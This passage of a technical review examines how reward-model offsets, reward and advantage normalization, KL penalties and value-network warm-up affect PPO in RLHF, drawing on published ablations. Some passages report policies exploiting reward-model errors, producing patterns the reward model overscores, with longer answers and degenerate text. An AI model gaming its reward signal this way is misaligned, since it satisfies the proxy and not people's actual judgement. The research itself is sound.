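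The shares imply that offsets inflate a pooled standard deviation by a factor of $1/\sqrt{1-S}$, which is 1.2 to 1.7 for these models. If a recipe applies a KL penalty after dividing rewards by that standard deviation, the penalty becomes stronger relative to the reward by the same factor.

The gap between models and people is harder to interpret. One person rated each HelpSteer response, and noise in single ratings lowers the human share. Correcting for this noise raises the share from 0.26 to between 0.32 and 0.55, depending on the estimate of the raters' reliability. HelpSteer2 used different raters, a different rating procedure and responses from other sources. It's unclear from the study which of these differences brought HelpSteer2's human share to zero.

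The Bradley–Terry loss does not constrain per-prompt offsets, but this is probably not the main reason for the high shares. On HelpSteer2, the three models trained on ratings had shares of 0.34, 0.51 and 0.57, not clearly lower than the 0.45, 0.53 and 0.64 of the three trained on pairs. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, which were simply prompted for a rating digit, had shares of 0.46 and 0.50.

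### Where the offsets come from

Part of the offset comes from the responses, since answers to the same prompt tend to resemble one another. When the researchers replaced every prompt with one generic instruction, the six models' shares on HelpSteer2 were still 0.44 to 0.59. But the replacement removed nearly all the useful information. On HelpSteer, the correlation between a prompt's average model score and its average human rating fell from between 0.40 and 0.58 with the real prompts to between −0.03 and 0.15 with the generic instruction.

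Some of the offset between prompts seems to be an artifact. On HelpSteer2, every released reward model gave lower scores to responses to the longer half of the single-turn prompts, by 0.02 to 0.39 standard deviations, although human ratings hardly differed between the halves. Rewording a prompt had little effect, with three paraphrases accounting for at most 5% of the variance in scores. Offsets that persist after rewording are at least regular enough for a value network to learn.

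A developer can't measure a prompt's offset by scoring a stock reply to that prompt. In a test of this method, the stock reply was a polite sentence that promised to help. The rank correlation across prompts between its score and the average score of the real responses ranged from −0.30 to 0.40, depending on the reward model.

*Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* measures how the prompt affects the reward score of a fixed response, using pairs of prompts that differ only in the race or gender they mention. A reward model from the widely used open Skywork family gave the same response a higher score under the white and male prompts. The gap was larger for responses that the language model had written to those prompts, so it depends on the response as well as the prompt. A baseline would remove the constant part of the gap but not the part that varies with the response.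 The paper's remedy is to score the responses to both prompts in a pair under the same prompt.

*Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing* (Hasanaliyev, Alberti and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on whether a value network could predict offsets. The study used 4,000 prompts, a quarter each from coding, mathematics, instruction following and general chat. Five language models answered every prompt 32 times, and a reward model scored the answers. The researchers then fitted a linear model to predict a prompt's average score from an off-the-shelf embedding, a list of 1,024 numbers that represents the prompt's text.

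With OpenAssistant's reward model, the linear model explained 46% to 59% of the variance in average scores on prompts it had not seen, depending on which language model wrote the answers. Part of that comes from differences between the four kinds of prompt. Within mathematics it explained 19% to 34%, and within general chat 39% to 49%. With GRM-2B as the reward model, the linear model did well overall but poorly within mathematics for four of the five language models, because GRM-2B's scores for mathematics prompts lie close together. For a reward model like that, separate statistics for each kind of prompt could remove much of the offset.

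Hasanaliyev and colleagues found this predictability somewhat surprising and suggest two reasons, both of which they call speculation. Preference data usually contain many prompts with few responses each, which may push the network towards a single scale for all prompts. Raters may also mark down refusals whatever the prompt, which gives prompts something in common.

*Poolwise* reports lower figures, with a similar model explaining 7% to 31% of the variance on HelpSteer2. Each average there comes from only two responses, so much of its variance is noise that can't be predicted from the prompt. If $S$ is 0.5 and the baseline captures half the variance of the offsets, the PPO gradient has about 75% of the variance it would have without a per-prompt baseline. A perfect baseline would leave 50%.

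### Do the offsets carry information?

If offsets were arbitrary, removing them could only help comparisons of scores across prompts. *Poolwise* tests this with a data-filtering task. It pools 1,512 HelpSteer responses (four for each of 378 prompts), keeps the 30% with the highest scores, and checks how human raters judged those 454.

Selecting responses at random gave an average helpfulness of 2.83, selecting by the human ratings themselves gave 3.73, and selecting by the raw scores of the six models gave 3.20 to 3.33. Subtracting a reference mean from every score lowered the helpfulness of the selected responses for all six models, although it left every ranking within a prompt unchanged. The reference mean was the average score of twelve other responses to the same prompt, written by two small language models.

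| Reward model | Learned from | Between-prompt share, HelpSteer2 | Between-prompt share, HelpSteer | Change in selected helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | Pairs | 0.53 | 0.56 | −0.33 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | Pairs | 0.45 | 0.65 | −0.26 |
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-RM | Pairs | 0.64 | 0.61 | −0.15 |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | Ratings | 0.34 | 0.58 | −0.15 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | Ratings | 0.51 | 0.49 | −0.13 |
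| DPA (Mistral-7B) | Ratings | 0.57 | 0.45 | −0.07 |

For the first model in the table, subtracting the mean replaced half of the selected responses. The removed responses had an average rating of 3.31 and their replacements 2.65, so the average rating of the selection fell by half the difference, 0.33. That drop is three quarters of the model's advantage over random selection. For DPA, the drop is about a seventh of its advantage.

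The two models that lost most were trained only on pairs, so their offsets are informative even though the training loss doesn't determine them. This contradicts Wu and colleagues, who advise never comparing scores across prompts. Subtracting the mean also made selection worse on a set of instruction-following prompts for all six models, and on news summaries for five of the six.

How strongly a prompt's average model score correlates with human ratings or votes depends on the dataset. On HelpSteer, the average model score for half of a prompt's responses had a correlation of 0.22 to 0.31 with the average human rating for the other half, not far below the 0.38 between human ratings of the two halves. On HelpSteer2, the correlation between model scores and human ratings was close to zero. On a set of Reddit posts with vote counts, the correlation between model scores and votes was at most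 0.09, compared with 0.54 between votes on the two halves, though votes partly reflect how many people saw each post.

Training can also make the offsets more informative. For a group of responses to one prompt, let $r_j$ be the scores and $h_j$ the ratings. The squared error of a reward model that learns from ratings splits into

$$\frac1n\sum_j (r_j-h_j)^2=\underbrace{\frac1n\sum_j\big[(r_j-\bar r)-(h_j-\bar h)\big]^2}_{\text{differences within the prompt}}+\underbrace{(\bar r-\bar h)^2}_{\text{the prompt's mean}}.$$

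The researchers trained small reward models in three ways: with the correct mean $\bar h$, with means shuffled between prompts, and without the second term. They used two model sizes and five seeds for each condition, and tested on 1,123 new prompts. For the models with 1.7 billion parameters, the selected responses had an average rating of 3.35 with correct means and 3.23 both with shuffled means and without the term. The models trained with correct means did best in every seed at both sizes.

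The version without the term ranked answers to the same prompt best. It ordered 76.1% of pairs correctly, against 75.3% for the version with correct means. This small advantage may not generalize, since the version with correct means did better, 68.1% to 65.0%, when the training pairs came from HelpSteer2 instead.

Another way to get comparable scores is to train on people's reactions to single responses. *WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) collected 186,000 responses from real chatbot conversations and used a language model to sort each user's next message into four levels, from explicit rejection to explicit satisfaction. Its reward model predicts the probability of exceeding each level, and the score is the expected level, from 1 to 4. It distinguished well-received from badly received responses across different conversations better than conventional reward models did.

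That test closely resembles the model's training task. In the *Poolwise* comparison, the 8-billion-parameter WildReward model selected responses with an average rating of 3.24, within the range of the six core models. The average fell by 0.17 when the researchers subtracted reference means. Training for comparable scores gave the model no visible advantage in this comparison.

### Why selection needs the offset and a policy gradient doesn't

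Suppose raters give the two answers to prompt A a 4 and a 3, and the two answers to prompt B a 2 and a 1, and the reward model's scores match. The best two of the four answers are both to prompt A, with an average rating of 3.5. Subtracting each prompt's mean removes the information that A's answers are better, because the scores become +0.5 and −0.5 on both prompts. A filter that keeps the two highest scores then selects the better answer to each prompt, and the average rating falls to 3.

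PPO can't use that information, because the policy doesn't choose its prompts. It has to answer B even if its answers to B tend to be poor, and the update should make the better answer more likely. The centered scores of +0.5 and −0.5 are enough for this. The raw scores give the same expected gradient but add noise.

A reward model whose offsets matched each prompt's true average quality would still need a baseline, because that average also varies between prompts. Hasanaliyev and colleagues' application, which sends each prompt to the language model with the highest predicted score, doesn't need comparable offsets either. It compares language models on the same prompt, so the offset also cancels there.

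### The spread within each prompt

Much less is known about how the scale $s(x)$ varies between prompts. The share $S$ depends on $s(x)$ only through the average of $s(x)^2$ over prompts, so $s(x)$ could vary much more in one reward model than in another with the same share. Hasanaliyev and colleagues sampled 32 answers per prompt, which is enough to estimate each $s(x)$ reasonably well, but they predict only the mean.

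The quality judgements suggest that real reward scales should differ greatly between prompts. All four responses had the same rating on 57 of the 378 HelpSteer prompts. For 218 of the 541 instruction-following prompts, an automatic checker passed all six responses, and for another 54 it failed all six, so it found no difference between responses on about half of the prompts.

Part of the variation in scale may come from how reward models are trained. *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment* (2025) reports that Bradley–Terry training makes the norms (lengths) of the network's final hidden states vary too much, and links this to overfitting. A reward model's score is usually a linear function of that hidden state, so a longer state in the same direction gives a more extreme score. The paper proposes a penalty that pushes the sum of the scores in each training batch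 toward zero.

### From fixed responses to a training run

During PPO, $a(x)$ changes as the policy's answers change. *Poolwise* gives a sense of how much the choice of answers matters. Using six reference answers from one small model instead of twelve from two changed the loss in selected helpfulness by up to 0.09, and the change was clearly more than noise for two of the six reward models. A share measured on a fixed dataset can therefore be too high or too low for a given policy. If a policy's samples resemble one another more than the dataset's responses do, the within-prompt spread is smaller and the share is higher.

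Constants may not transfer between sets of prompts either. In *Poolwise*, a score threshold that kept 30% of the responses in one half of HelpSteer kept 26% to 35% in the other half, but 46% to 60% on HelpSteer2 for five of the six models. The increase could come from better responses in HelpSteer2 or from a shift in offsets, and the test doesn't distinguish between them. Either would also make a reference bias inaccurate if developers set it on different prompts from those used in PPO, as Ouyang and colleagues did.

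A variance share also can't show whether removing offsets produces a better model. The researchers tried once to connect their measurements to training, using DPO instead of PPO. They trained one policy on data filtered by raw scores and another on data filtered by centered scores. The two sets overlapped little, but judges did not prefer either policy. Both policies won only 50% to 51% of comparisons against the model they started from, so the training had too little effect to show whether the choice of filter matters.

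## Ablations of reward normalization in language-model PPO

Few studies have compared PPO runs on the same language model that differ only in how rewards are treated. These studies found little or no gain from shifting or rescaling every reward by the same numbers. In one ablation, whitening made summaries shorter, and the judge preferred them less often. In another, clipping seems only to have delayed a collapse. Nearly every comparison is harder to interpret because rescaling rewards can change the strength of the KL penalty, and many treatments change the length of the answers, which affects both the reward and the judge's verdict.

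### Whitening rewards on the summarization task

Huang and colleagues used PPO to train open Pythia language models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, with and without the `whiten` step on rewards. GPT-3.5 then compared each model's summaries of validation-set posts with the human-written references, shown in random order. The main runs used four random seeds per model size. Huang and colleagues don't state whether the whitened runs did too, and they plot those runs' win rates without giving the numbers.

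GPT-3.5 preferred the summaries of the best 6.9-billion-parameter model trained without reward whitening to the human ones nearly 80% of the time. Whitening lowered the win rate and shortened the summaries. Because longer summaries generally won more often, Huang and colleagues also compared summaries of similar length relative to the reference. The whitened and unwhitened models then did about equally well. This comparison used the largest model and one seed.

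Length seems to account for the gap, but whitening could still be harmful because it shortened the summaries. Whether that is a loss depends on why GPT-3.5 favored longer summaries, and Huang and colleagues leave open whether those are better or the judge is just biased toward length.

Output length is a common confounder in RLHF. *A Long Way to Go* (2023) found that PPO clearly lengthened answers in every setting the paper tested and that reward scores rose with length. PPO can therefore raise reward by lengthening answers, and a treatment that merely weakens PPO may lose votes because its answers are shorter.

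A stronger KL penalty would have this effect, since it would keep the policy closer to the supervised model, whose summaries are shorter. But this is probably not the explanation here, because whitening apparently acts on rewards that already include the penalty.

The constant that `whiten` adds back to every token is a better candidate. It penalizes every token when scores average 4.5, but its sign depends on that average. If the starting policy's summaries have 40 tokens and average −3, close to the two supervised summaries that Huang and colleagues print, with a standard deviation of 1.9, whitening adds about 0.06 to every token's reward. It would then favor longer summaries early in the run and shorter ones later. Dividing by the standard deviation without adding anything back would test this explanation.

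The results from the smallest models are weak evidence about whitening. Two 1-billion-parameter runs drifted about 50 and 85 nats from the supervised model, and GPT-3.5 preferred their summaries to the references less than 20% of the time. Both policies had learned to write words without spaces between them. The reward models of that size agreed with GPT-3.5 on only about 40% of pairs, compared with 73% and 77% for the two larger sizes. When the reward model and the judge disagree so often, a change that helps PPO maximize the reward can lower the win rate.

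### Scaling and clipping on a 7-billion-parameter model

Zheng and colleagues tested more treatments, on dialogue. They started from a 7-billion-parameter Chinese model that they had fine-tuned on a million instructions, and ran PPO for a fixed number of steps on a random subset of their data. To save time, they stopped the comparison runs before they reached their best results. For each treatment they plotted reward, KL divergence from the starting model, answer length and perplexity, which is low when the model assigns high probability to its own text. They report no seeds and no win rates for the individual treatments.

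Plain PPO failed in these experiments even though its training loss converged and its reward kept rising. Neither people nor GPT-4 found that higher rewards meant better answers. The policy had learned to produce patterns that the reward model scored too highly, and its answers became longer and more predictable. Zheng and colleagues therefore tracked length, perplexity and divergence for signs of collapse.

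Dividing rewards by the standard deviation of a rolling sum made no visible difference to any of this. The algebra predicts this for runs without a KL penalty, and these runs apparently had none, since Zheng and colleagues introduce the penalty as a separate remedy.

Normalizing and clipping the rewards steadied the runs. With a tight clipping limit of 0.3, training stayed stable throughout, but the curves kept drifting upwards, and Zheng and colleagues expect that the policy would have collapsed in a longer run. Runs with looser limits began the same way, then moved the policy further and reached higher rewards in the second half, but human raters did not find the answers better. Normalizing advantages within each minibatch and then clipping them severely had much the same effect as clipping rewards.

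The benefits of the tricks were not additive. In supplementary runs, limits on the advantages and on the value loss interfered with each other. Two combinations converged: reward scaling with a clipped value loss, and normalizing and clipping both rewards and advantages. The first may work because a value network with clipped updates can fit smaller rewards more easily.

Only penalties on the policy's KL divergence or entropy gave lasting stability. PPO-max, the final recipe, combines a KL penalty with normalized and clipped rewards, a pre-trained value network and several other changes. In English, people preferred PPO-max's answers on 62% of harmlessness prompts and the supervised model's on 5%. On helpfulness prompts, they preferred PPO-max's answers 44% of the time and the supervised model's 30%. These results are for the whole recipe, so they do not show how much reward normalization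 contributed.

### Earlier results from control tasks

Much of this advice came to RLHF from control tasks such as simulated robots. In *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (2020), Logan Engstrom and colleagues traced much of PPO's apparent superiority to small choices in the code, including reward scaling, which helped. In *What Matters for On-Policy Deep Actor-Critic Methods?* (2021), Marcin Andrychowicz and colleagues found no significant improvement from normalizing advantages. Zheng and colleagues, who cite both papers, got a different result on scaling. They also found clipping useful, although the work on control tasks had suggested that it has no effect or even hurts in some settings.

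Results on reward scaling from control tasks may not transfer to RLHF, where the scale of rewards is much less of a problem. The designer of a control task chooses the units of its rewards, and the total for a run can be tiny or in the thousands. In RLHF, the Bradley–Terry loss sets the reward model's units by tying differences in score to preference rates. The scores from Huang and colleagues' reward models had standard deviations between 1.4 and 1.9, so dividing by them changes the rewards little.

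A robot's policy and value networks usually start with random weights and learn from a reward at every time step. In RLHF, the policy starts as a capable language model and receives one score per answer. The value network often starts as a copy of the reward model, so its outputs are already on the reward model's scale.

The most important difference between games and RLHF is what the reward represents. In a game, the score is the goal, so a trick that helps PPO raise it faster is an improvement. But in RLHF the reward only approximates people's judgement, and the same trick can help PPO find the reward model's mistakes faster.

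### When rescaling changes the KL penalty

If the KL penalty enters after the rescaling, dividing rewards by 2 restrains the policy as much as doubling $\beta$. In Zheng and colleagues' experiments, lowering $\beta$ by itself consistently raised both the reward and the divergence from the starting model. An ablation that changes the reward's scale but keeps $\beta$ fixed can produce the same curves, so a reader may credit normalization with an effect of $\beta$.

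In *Aligning Language Models for Icelandic Legal Text Summarization* (2025), PPO on a model with 1.3 billion parameters was highly unstable at first. The policy learned to produce empty lines, random characters and unfinished words, while the reward and the KL divergence shot up. After the researchers normalized the reward model's output to mean 0 and standard deviation 1 at the start of training, the runs became much more stable but learned slowly, and the final model did not outperform its starting point. Normalization may have acted like a larger $\beta$, which would also make training more stable and slower. However, the paper only compares training before and after the change, without a controlled ablation, and normalization changed the reward's zero point and scale at the same time.

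A divisor that changes during training is worse, because the effective $\beta$ changes with it. *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback Using Contrastive Rewards* (2024) describes PPO runs on 7-billion-parameter Llama models that at first divided rewards by their running standard deviation. The standard deviation kept growing, so the rewards shrank. The researchers report that removing the division gave better results, but they give no numbers. If the penalty was applied after the division and the standard deviation grew from 1 to 2.5, the penalty became 2.5 times as strong relative to the reward by the end of the run.

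Normalization clearly helps when the learned reward is combined with another reward whose fixed scale developers want to keep. *FLOORA* (2026), about a language model for architectural design, adds a learned reward to automatic checks that score between 0 and 1. Without normalization, the learned score reached 28.7 ± 5.4 over three seeds, while the score for geometric correctness stayed at 0.38 ± 0.19. The policy had little incentive to improve on a check worth at most one point. The training used the critic-free method GRPO, but PPO would face the same imbalance.

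A fair test of rescaling has to separate its effect from that of $\beta$. Developers can retune $\beta$ for each version, or compare versions at equal divergence from the starting model. The adaptive coefficient that Ziegler and colleagues used in 2019 would roughly equalize divergence, since it steers every run towards the same average.

### Normalizing advantages instead of rewards

Advantage whitening does not change the balance between score and penalty, but it can do harm by amplifying small differences. *Best Practice Critic Optimization* reports a test in which a 1.5-billion-parameter model was trained on 1,460 mathematics problems, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Each of the 1,500 iterations used 1,024 sampled answers. Removing whitening left the training reward about the same and improved accuracy on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition that the model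 had not trained on.

Penghui Qi and colleagues, who ran the test, attribute this to what happens near the end of training. When the model solves almost every problem, nearly all advantages are close to zero and the updates should fade out. Whitening divides the advantages by their tiny standard deviation, which scales the remaining noise back up to full size. It also subtracts the batch mean, which can turn a small positive advantage into a negative one, so the policy learns to avoid an answer that was better than expected. In a larger experiment with about 40,300 problems, restoring whitening made the advantages grow during training again.

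This argument applies only partly to RLHF. With a reward of 0 or 1, a policy that reaches the maximum has nothing left to learn. Reward-model scores have no maximum, and answers to the same prompt usually keep differing, so the standard deviation need not shrink towards zero.

The same amplification can erase a coefficient that developers set by hand. *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently* (2025) rewards correct answers and subtracts a length penalty with weight $\alpha$. Suppose that every answer is correct and the rewards are spread evenly between $1-\alpha$ and 1. Their mean is $1-\alpha/2$ and their standard deviation $\alpha/\sqrt{12}$, so the shortest answer gets the normalized advantage

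$$\frac{1-(1-\alpha/2)}{\alpha/\sqrt{12}}=\sqrt3,$$

whatever the value of $\alpha$. In the experiment, normalization quickly cut both the length of the answers and their accuracy. A KL penalty could behave in a similar way in a batch whose scores hardly differ, because the differences in the penalty would then fill the whole normalized range.

*Magistral* (2025), on Mistral's reasoning models, used GRPO and compared normalizing advantages over a minibatch, normalizing them over the answers to one prompt, and not normalizing them. Evaluation results and growth in answer length did not differ significantly among the three.

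Normalizing within each prompt also has a drawback, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the differences between rewards. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) compares a prompt whose answers score 0, 0.5 and 1 with one whose answers score 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55. The differences are ten times as large in the first set, but both sets become −1.22, 0 and 1.22 after normalization. In one diagnostic run, also without a value network, subtracting only the mean led to faster improvement later in training and a higher peak than also dividing by the standard deviation.

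### Shifting rewards, and the missing test of the reference bias

A literature search found no experiment that changes only the reference bias in PPO with a learned reward model. The closest experiments add a constant to rewards given several times per answer, which has a quite different effect from adding one to a single reward per answer.

*Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model* (2025) splits each answer into short segments and gives each segment its own reward. It compares four normalization schemes in PPO on Phi3-mini, a 3.8-billion-parameter model, with a KL coefficient of 0.01 and language models as judges. In the table, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval, a set of 805 test instructions, corrects for the judge's bias toward long answers.

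| Normalization | AlpacaEval win rate (%) | Length-controlled (%) | Average length (characters) | Arena-Hard win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model, no PPO | 14.4 | 18.9 | 1,473 | 25.1 |
| None | 24.1 | 19.6 | 2,446 | 29.9 |
| Mean and standard deviation of all segments | 22.1 | 17.3 | 2,420 | 31.3 |
| Mean and standard deviation of final segments | 24.7 | 20.3 | 2,551 | 29.2 |
| Mean and standard deviation that depend on position | 34.5 | 31.1 | 2,257 | 34.0 |

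Normalizing with one mean and one standard deviation was no better than not normalizing. The differences of about two points between the first three PPO versions are within sampling error for 805 instructions. Longer answers also explain most of those versions' gains on AlpacaEval. Without normalization, PPO raised the plain win rate by almost ten points but the length-controlled win rate by less than one, while answers became two thirds longer.

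The last scheme is still global because it treats all prompts alike, but it adjusts for a segment's position in the answer. It did far better on every measure. Typical segment rewards differ between the early and late parts of an answer, so shifting them all by one constant leaves rewards too high or too low at some positions. A constant shift also accumulates over segments, so raising every segment's reward by 0.1 adds 3 points to an answer with 30 segments but 2 points to one with 20. The scheme rescales the rewards too, which changes the relative weight of the KL penalty, so the gain may not come from the shifts alone.

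*ProRL* (2026) shows how strong this effect of shifting rewards can be. It trains a recommender that builds a path of items and receives a reward at each step. The paper divides the rewards by their standard deviation, then tests offsets of 0, −0.2, −0.4, −0.6, −0.8 and −1. With offsets near 0, the average reward per step stayed positive, and within ten epochs the model settled on paths of about ten items, the maximum. Only a very narrow range of offsets worked.

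A reference bias is added once per answer, so it doesn't act as a per-token reward or penalty in this way. It probably affects the value network's early errors and how the fixed reward of −1 for unfinished answers compares with the scores of finished ones. An ablation could keep one reward model and one $\beta$, add −5, 0 or 5 to every score without shifting the value network's initial predictions to match, and track length and the share of unfinished answers over several seeds. Developers who skip the bias may already be running an uncontrolled version of this test, since a reward model's average score can differ by several points between seeds.

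### Subtracting a separate constant for each prompt

*Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback Using Contrastive Rewards* corrects for the prompt offset directly. Before PPO, the supervised model answers each prompt up to five times, and the average reward of those answers is the prompt's baseline. PPO then trains on the new answer's reward minus that baseline. It still uses its value network.

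The method did better than ordinary PPO, but the size of the gain depended heavily on the judge. On Anthropic's dialogue data, its answers scored higher 54% of the time under one independent reward model and 77% under another. On a safety dataset, the figures were 52% and 76%. On about 100 harmlessness prompts, GPT-4, with human raters judging the unclear cases, preferred the method in 32% of comparisons and ordinary PPO in 15%, with ties in the rest.

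Varying the number of baseline answers helps test the mechanism. In open reward models, offsets vary about as much between prompts as scores vary within a prompt. A baseline from one sampled answer therefore adds about as much error, on average, as it removes, and should bring no gain. Averaging five answers cuts the variance of that error to a fifth. On helpfulness prompts, the margin over ordinary PPO was 3 points with one baseline answer, 15 with three and 19 with five, as this reasoning predicts. On harmlessness prompts, the margins were 16, 12 and 18, with no trend. Each margin has a standard error of roughly 7 to 9 points, so the helpfulness trend could be chance.

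The experiment doesn't isolate the offset either, because the researchers also rescaled the new rewards. They reasoned that subtracting a baseline is like lowering the learning rate, although a baseline leaves the expected gradient unchanged. To compensate, they multiplied each contrastive reward by

$$\frac{\text{running mean of the raw reward}}{\text{running mean of the contrastive reward}}.$$

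This factor depends on the reward model's arbitrary zero point. Suppose the policy has improved by 1 point over the supervised model. If the supervised model's answers average 4, the factor is 5. If a reference bias shifts their average to 0, the factor is 1. If they average −2, the factor is −1, and PPO would train the policy towards worse answers. When the factor is 5 and the KL penalty is added after the factor is applied, the penalty is five times weaker relative to the reward than in ordinary PPO. This alone could explain part of the difference between the two methods.

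## Experiments on the value network

If PPO's value network already predicted a prompt's offset well, there would be no need to estimate it by sampling extra answers, as the contrastive-reward method does. Direct tests suggest that value networks learn roughly how much reward to expect on a prompt but are close to chance at judging whether a half-written answer is getting better or worse. All of these tests used math problems with a reward for a correct final answer, so they are only indirect evidence about preference scores.

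### What the network learns to predict

In language models, as Lambert notes, the value network predicts the remaining reward after the KL penalties. With $\lambda=1$, its target at token $t$ is

$$G_t=r(x,y)-\beta\sum_{k\ge t}\log\frac{\pi(y_k\mid h_k)}{\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y_k\mid h_k)}.$$

The squared error is smallest when the prediction equals $V^*(h_t)$, the mean of $G_t over all the ways the policy might finish the answer. At the first token the network has read only the prompt, so the ideal prediction is the prompt offset $a(x)$ minus the expected KL penalty. The penalty is zero when training starts, so the ideal first prediction equals the offset. If the policy's KL divergence from its starting point later reaches 10 nats on that prompt, with $\beta=0.05$, the ideal first prediction is 0.5 below the offset.

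From there, the ideal prediction changes only when a new token carries information about the final score. Leaving the KL penalty aside,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[V^*(h_{t+1})\mid h_t\big]=V^*(h_t),\qquad \sum_t\mathbb{E}\big[(V^*(h_{t+1})-V^*(h_t))^2\big]=s(x)^2,$$

where the last value in the sum is the score itself. The equation on the left holds because the current prediction already averages over every token that could come next. It makes the successive changes uncorrelated, so their variances add up to the variance of the whole score, which is the equation on the right.

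A real network's error, $e_t=V(h_t)-V^*(h_t)$, therefore has two parts. The offset error $e_1$ is the difference between the first prediction and the prompt's average. The tracking error $e_t-e_1$ is the error in how much the prediction has changed since then. A network that repeats a correct first prediction at every token has no offset error and a large tracking error.

If half of the variance in reward scores lies between prompts, a network that predicts each prompt's correct offset at every token removes that half when $\lambda=1$. If information about the score arrives evenly over the answer, perfect tracking would remove another quarter of the total on average, because the remaining uncertainty shrinks steadily from the first token to the last. Learning the offsets therefore removes more variance than tracking does, and it is also easier.

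The summary from Huang and colleagues that ends "leave me alone?" also shows how far a fresh copy of the reward model is from this ideal. The reward model's output lies between −4.5 and −7.0 on the six opening tokens, "Been with GF for 5", but the finished summary scores 0.65. A good value network would start at the policy's average score for this post and stay nearly flat over an opening that many summaries of the post could share. It would rise or fall when the summary includes or omits the main point, and end close to 0.65. The reward model's output instead drops by two points at the word "for", which has almost no bearing on the summary's quality.

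For the logged summary that scored 4.50, the target with $\lambda=1$ would be 4.50 minus the KL penalties for the remaining tokens, so it would be almost the same at each of the summary's 40 or 50 tokens. Huang and colleagues describe the trained value network as acting like a reward model for every token, but it differs from a reward model on an unfinished text because it should predict the score of the finished summary.

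Each summary thus provides roughly one fact about its post. To learn tracking, the network has to compare summaries that start alike but end with different scores. Because each post has only eight or nine summaries, the network has to learn most of its tracking from other posts.

### Separate or shared weights

Ziegler and colleagues (2019) used one network for both the policy and the value function. Stiennon and colleagues compared this design with two separate networks, which reached a clearly higher reward. The separate networks needed more memory, since the value network was as large as the policy.

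The ablation measures reward, not the accuracy of the value predictions. It may also combine two changes, separating the value network from the policy and changing its initialization, because the separate network started as a copy of the reward model and a shared one cannot.

Reward offsets are one reason that sharing weights between the policy and the value network could hurt. The gradient of the value loss on the shared weights is proportional to the prediction error. If the network misses an offset of 5 on a prompt whose answers differ in reward by about 1, the error is near 5 for good and bad answers alike. Most of the gradient then corrects the overall level of the prediction, which changes weights that the policy uses to generate text. A reference bias would reduce this disturbance by removing the average offset before training starts.

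### Starting weights and warm-up

Huang and colleagues cite Michael Noukhovitch and colleagues for the claim that initializing the value network from the reward model improves the first policy updates and reduces drift from the starting model. Zheng and colleagues doubted that a model trained to score whole answers is the best starting point for a network that makes a prediction at every token, and they tested alternatives on their 7-billion-parameter model.

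In one run they started the value network from the supervised model, with a new, randomly initialized output layer. It converged to much the same result as a run that started from the reward model, differing only in numerical stability early on. In another run they trained the value network alone before updating the policy, which made PPO more stable. They recommend this pre-training instead of the usual learning rate warmup, and interpret early fluctuations as a sign that training is still mainly fitting the value network and not yet moving the policy in a consistent direction.

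The similar results suggest that a value network doesn't need to inherit its offsets from the reward model. But the runs used PPO-max, which normalizes the reward model's outputs. A copied value network therefore starts on the reward model's raw scale, while a new output layer probably starts near zero, the average normalized reward. This could have reduced the advantage of copying. The plots show reward, divergence and perplexity, which aren't enough to determine the offset error or the tracking error.

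Zheng and colleagues describe pre-training the value network until its loss approached zero. On new answers this is impossible at the first token, because answers to the same prompt score differently and the network can't predict which one the policy will generate. A loss near zero would mean that the network had memorized the scores of particular answers.

Warm-up matters far more when answers are long. In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on competition mathematics, with a long chain of thought (CoT) before each answer. A rule-based checker gave 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, and there was no KL penalty. With a value network copied from a reward model, ordinary PPO made answers much shorter and lowered accuracy.

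The cause was the pattern visible in the Reddit summary. The copied network gave lower values to earlier tokens, so its predictions rose along the answer regardless of content. Early tokens therefore received the largest advantages, and the policy learned to favor early tokens over long answers. This is a tracking error, because an error of the same size at every token would not have made the predictions rise.

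Yuan and colleagues froze the policy, sampled answers from it, and trained the value network on the answers' actual rewards. The loss fell quickly at first and then slowly. They call the fast stage "range alignment" and the slow stage "knowledge injection", in which they think the network learns which tokens are good. The loss curve alone can't confirm this second interpretation, because learning which problems are hard would lower the loss in the same way.

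Early in PPO training, accuracy on the AIME competition was 20.6%, 30.1% and 25.1% after pre-training the value network for 50, 100 and 150 steps, respectively. The researchers suspect that the network overfits after 100 steps. But AIME has only 30 questions a year, so the five-point drop between 100 and 150 steps is weak evidence.

The table shows how much the treatment of the value network mattered in two ablations from ByteDance. In its rows, *VAPO* reports the results of removing one change at a time from a recipe with seven changes to PPO, again on a 32-billion-parameter model.

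| Training recipe | AIME accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues, ordinary PPO | 5.6 |
| Value pre-training, one $\lambda$ for policy and value network | 29.4 |
| Value pre-training, separate values of $\lambda$ | 41.9 |
| *VAPO*, ordinary PPO | 5 |
| Full recipe without value pre-training | 11 |
| Full recipe without separate values of $\lambda$ | 33 |
| Full recipe | 60 |

The increase from 5.6% to 29.4% probably overstates the effect of pre-training. The 29.4% run has the same AIME results as another run in which the policy used $\lambda=1$, so $\lambda$ seems to have changed from 0.95 to 1 as well. The comparison in *VAPO* is cleaner, and there removing 50 warm-up steps lowered the score by 49 points. Neither ablation includes a value network that starts from the supervised model, which would not inherit the reward model's slope.

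Other groups have had mixed results with the full *VAPO* recipe. *Segmental Advantage Estimation* (2026) reports that no public code reproduces it. A reimplementation on Qwen3-4B improved quickly, then stalled after about 200 steps as the policy's outputs lost their variety too soon. Keeping only the length-dependent $\lambda$ worked better. In *TPPO*'s comparisons on seven mathematics tests, *VAPO* averaged 32.0% against 34.6% for ordinary PPO with a 4-billion-parameter model, and 37.6% against 37.5% with an 8-billion-parameter one. These results don't isolate the effect of warm-up, since the recipe also includes an imitation loss on correct answers and other changes.

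### Comparing predictions with sampled outcomes

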